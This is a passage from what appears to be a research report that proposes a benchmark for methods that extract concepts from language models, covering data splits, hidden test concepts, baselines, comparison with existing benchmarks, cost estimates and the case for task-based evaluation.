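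Selecting concepts with linear probes favours concepts that a weighted sum can detect. Agarwal compared each linear probe with a small neural network and excluded a concept from the statistical ranking of methods if the network's AUC was higher by at least 0.03. This excluded six of the 17 concepts on two of the models. A benchmark for extraction methods should report such concepts separately instead of dropping them, since a method that could recover them would be especially valuable.

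#### Splitting the data

Testers should choose a feature and score it on different kinds of text, such as newspapers and letters, as well as on different words. Otherwise, a feature for news style could score well as a feature for the past tense.

PoolBench shows how easily a probe can detect the source of a text instead of the concept. Its examples of bureaucratic style are US bills and its counterexamples are Yelp reviews, so a probe can do well by detecting the subject matter. The probe reached an average AUC of 0.94. Agarwal states that each concept must span at least three domains, but the source tables list only one or two for several concepts.

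A larger benchmark would also need to take more care with paired texts. Agarwal made the unhedged texts for PoolBench's hedging concept by removing or replacing words such as "perhaps" in the originals, so a simple search for these words should separate the hedged and unhedged texts well. Yet the average AUC was 0.41 for hedging and 0.39 for causation, whose texts were made the same way. Agarwal describes such scores as near chance and concludes that the models barely represent these concepts at the layers tested, but if the information were missing, the AUC should be about 0.5 rather than 0.4.

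A possible explanation is that the split put some passages in the training set and their near-identical rewrites in the test set. A probe that had memorized a passage would give its rewrite the same label, which is always wrong. This can't fully explain the result, because two other concepts with rewritten texts scored above 0.70. Still, keeping both texts of a pair in the same set would rule it out. The benchmark should also remove duplicates, as Agarwal did after finding 87 passages in both the training and test sets.

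#### Hiding some of the concepts

Researchers adjust their methods to do well on the tests they can see. Liu and colleagues tried 21 configurations of ConCA on Pythia-70M, each with several strengths of the sparsity penalty. They chose three partly by their scores on the same 27 relations that they used for the final comparison. This probably gave ConCA only a small advantage, since most configurations scored almost the same. But the advantage could grow as more researchers tune their methods on these relations.

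A larger benchmark could have about 60 public concepts for development and another 200 secret ones for testing. An independent group would run each submitted method on the secret concepts, limit the number of attempts and replace some concepts every year. The secret set needs different concepts, not just different words, because a method tuned to recover English tense could do well on new verbs without being any better at recovering another concept, such as stance.

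#### Baselines and repeated runs

The benchmark should report every score next to the scores of deliberately bad alternatives, including shuffled labels, random features, SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, and simple word counts. It should also score an artificial method that returns the correct answers, as Chanin did in his audit of SAEBench.

Researchers should also train each method several times, because adding concepts without adding training runs would bring less and less benefit. In ConCA's comparison, the standard deviation between training runs was at most about 0.01, so variation between concepts was probably the larger source of error. With 196 concepts, variation between runs would matter more. If both methods had a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs and each average came from three runs, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.04 instead of 0.03.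 With ten runs each, it would be just over 0.03.

### What existing benchmarks supply

No existing benchmark meets this specification, but most of its parts already exist somewhere.

| Benchmark | Concepts | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, word pairs for ConCA | 27 relations, plus 23 added later | A graded target, estimated by probes | Sentences, and pairs that reliably differ in one concept |
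| Toker and colleagues, LIBERTy | At least 8 in each of three datasets | Long texts with a recorded value for every concept | Pairs that isolate one concept, and a score for extracted features |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | 16,384 planted features | Certain knowledge of the right answer | Text, and features with meanings |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, labelled datasets | 113 yes-or-no questions | Varied texts and topics | Tense and number, graded labels |
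| Huang and colleagues, RAVEL | Attributes of five kinds of entity | A check that other attributes stay the same | Stance and discourse |
| Wu and colleagues, AxBench | 500 for each of two layers in two models | Many concepts, and texts that use related words in another sense | A source of concepts independent of SAEs |
| Appapogu and colleagues, MAxBench | 6 | Concepts with many values, some of them withheld | Grammar and stance, and enough concepts |
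| Agarwal, PoolBench | 17 | Long passages, and precision planned in advance | Languages other than English, and a ranking of extraction methods |

We can't simply add these parts together, because the benchmarks use different models and layers and define success differently. The most useful first step might be to run several existing tests on the same extraction methods, models and layers. This would also let us measure s instead of assuming its value.

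### What it would cost

We estimate the cost for 200 concepts with 100 pairs of texts each, or 40,000 texts. A language model could write them for a small part of the budget, and most of the cost would be for human work.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Defining each concept and its borderline cases | 4 hours per concept | 800 |
| Judging the concept's value in each text | 5 people, 30 seconds each | 1,667 |
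| Looking for unintended differences in each pair | 2 people, 1 minute each | 667 |
| Grading extra ambiguous texts, 20 per concept | 20 people, 30 seconds each | 667 |

This comes to roughly 3,800 hours, or $114,000 at $30 an hour. Longer texts or rarer languages would raise the estimate, and so would the orthogonal arrays, because readers would have to judge up to 20 concepts in each text. A cheaper version could have a language model judge everything and people check a tenth of its answers, but the model and the people would first have to agree well on each type of concept.

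Computing would add to the cost. Testing six methods on five language models, with five training runs for each combination, would take 150 runs. Liu and colleagues used 200 million tokens for each of theirs. Developers of a new method would need only a fraction as many runs, since they could reuse the results for older methods.

### The case for testing useful tasks instead

Some researchers would rather spend the money on testing whether interpretability methods are useful. They argue that people want correct concepts only as a means to detect deception, remove a bias or predict when a model will fail, and can measure success at these tasks without settling which concepts are correct. This avoids the problem of identifiability, because two different sets of features could both succeed at the same task.

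The record of SAEs partly supports this view. A concept benchmark might show steady progress while simple probes and prompts remained better for practical work. Chanin cites a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind researchers described negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. PoolBench adds a little evidence, because the method that ranked second at detecting concepts had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, when Agarwal used its directions to steer two of the three models. However, nearly all the steering effects in that study were small, so it can't show much about which methods steer well.

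testingthewaters proposes a simple standard of usefulness, which is whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This seems a good minimum for any method that claims to explain what a model will do.

A method can succeed at a task without recovering any concepts, as prompting does when it steers a model. Task scores are enough for someone who only wants a detector or a way to steer. But someone who wants to read a model's features to discover problems nobody has thought to test for needs more than task scores, because they have to trust the features on tasks that don't exist yet.

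Task-based tests also need to be checked against known answers. SCR and TPP, the two SAEBench measures that Chanin rejected, both resemble practical tasks, but SCR's worst fault appeared only when it was tested on planted features.

Researchers could test whether concept recovery matters for practical work by scoring about 30 varied extraction methods on a concept benchmark and on a set of useful tasks, then checking whether the methods that recover concepts better also do better on the tasks. With 29 methods, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. If they found none, the case for building a bigger answer key would be much weaker, at least for people who care mainly about those tasks.
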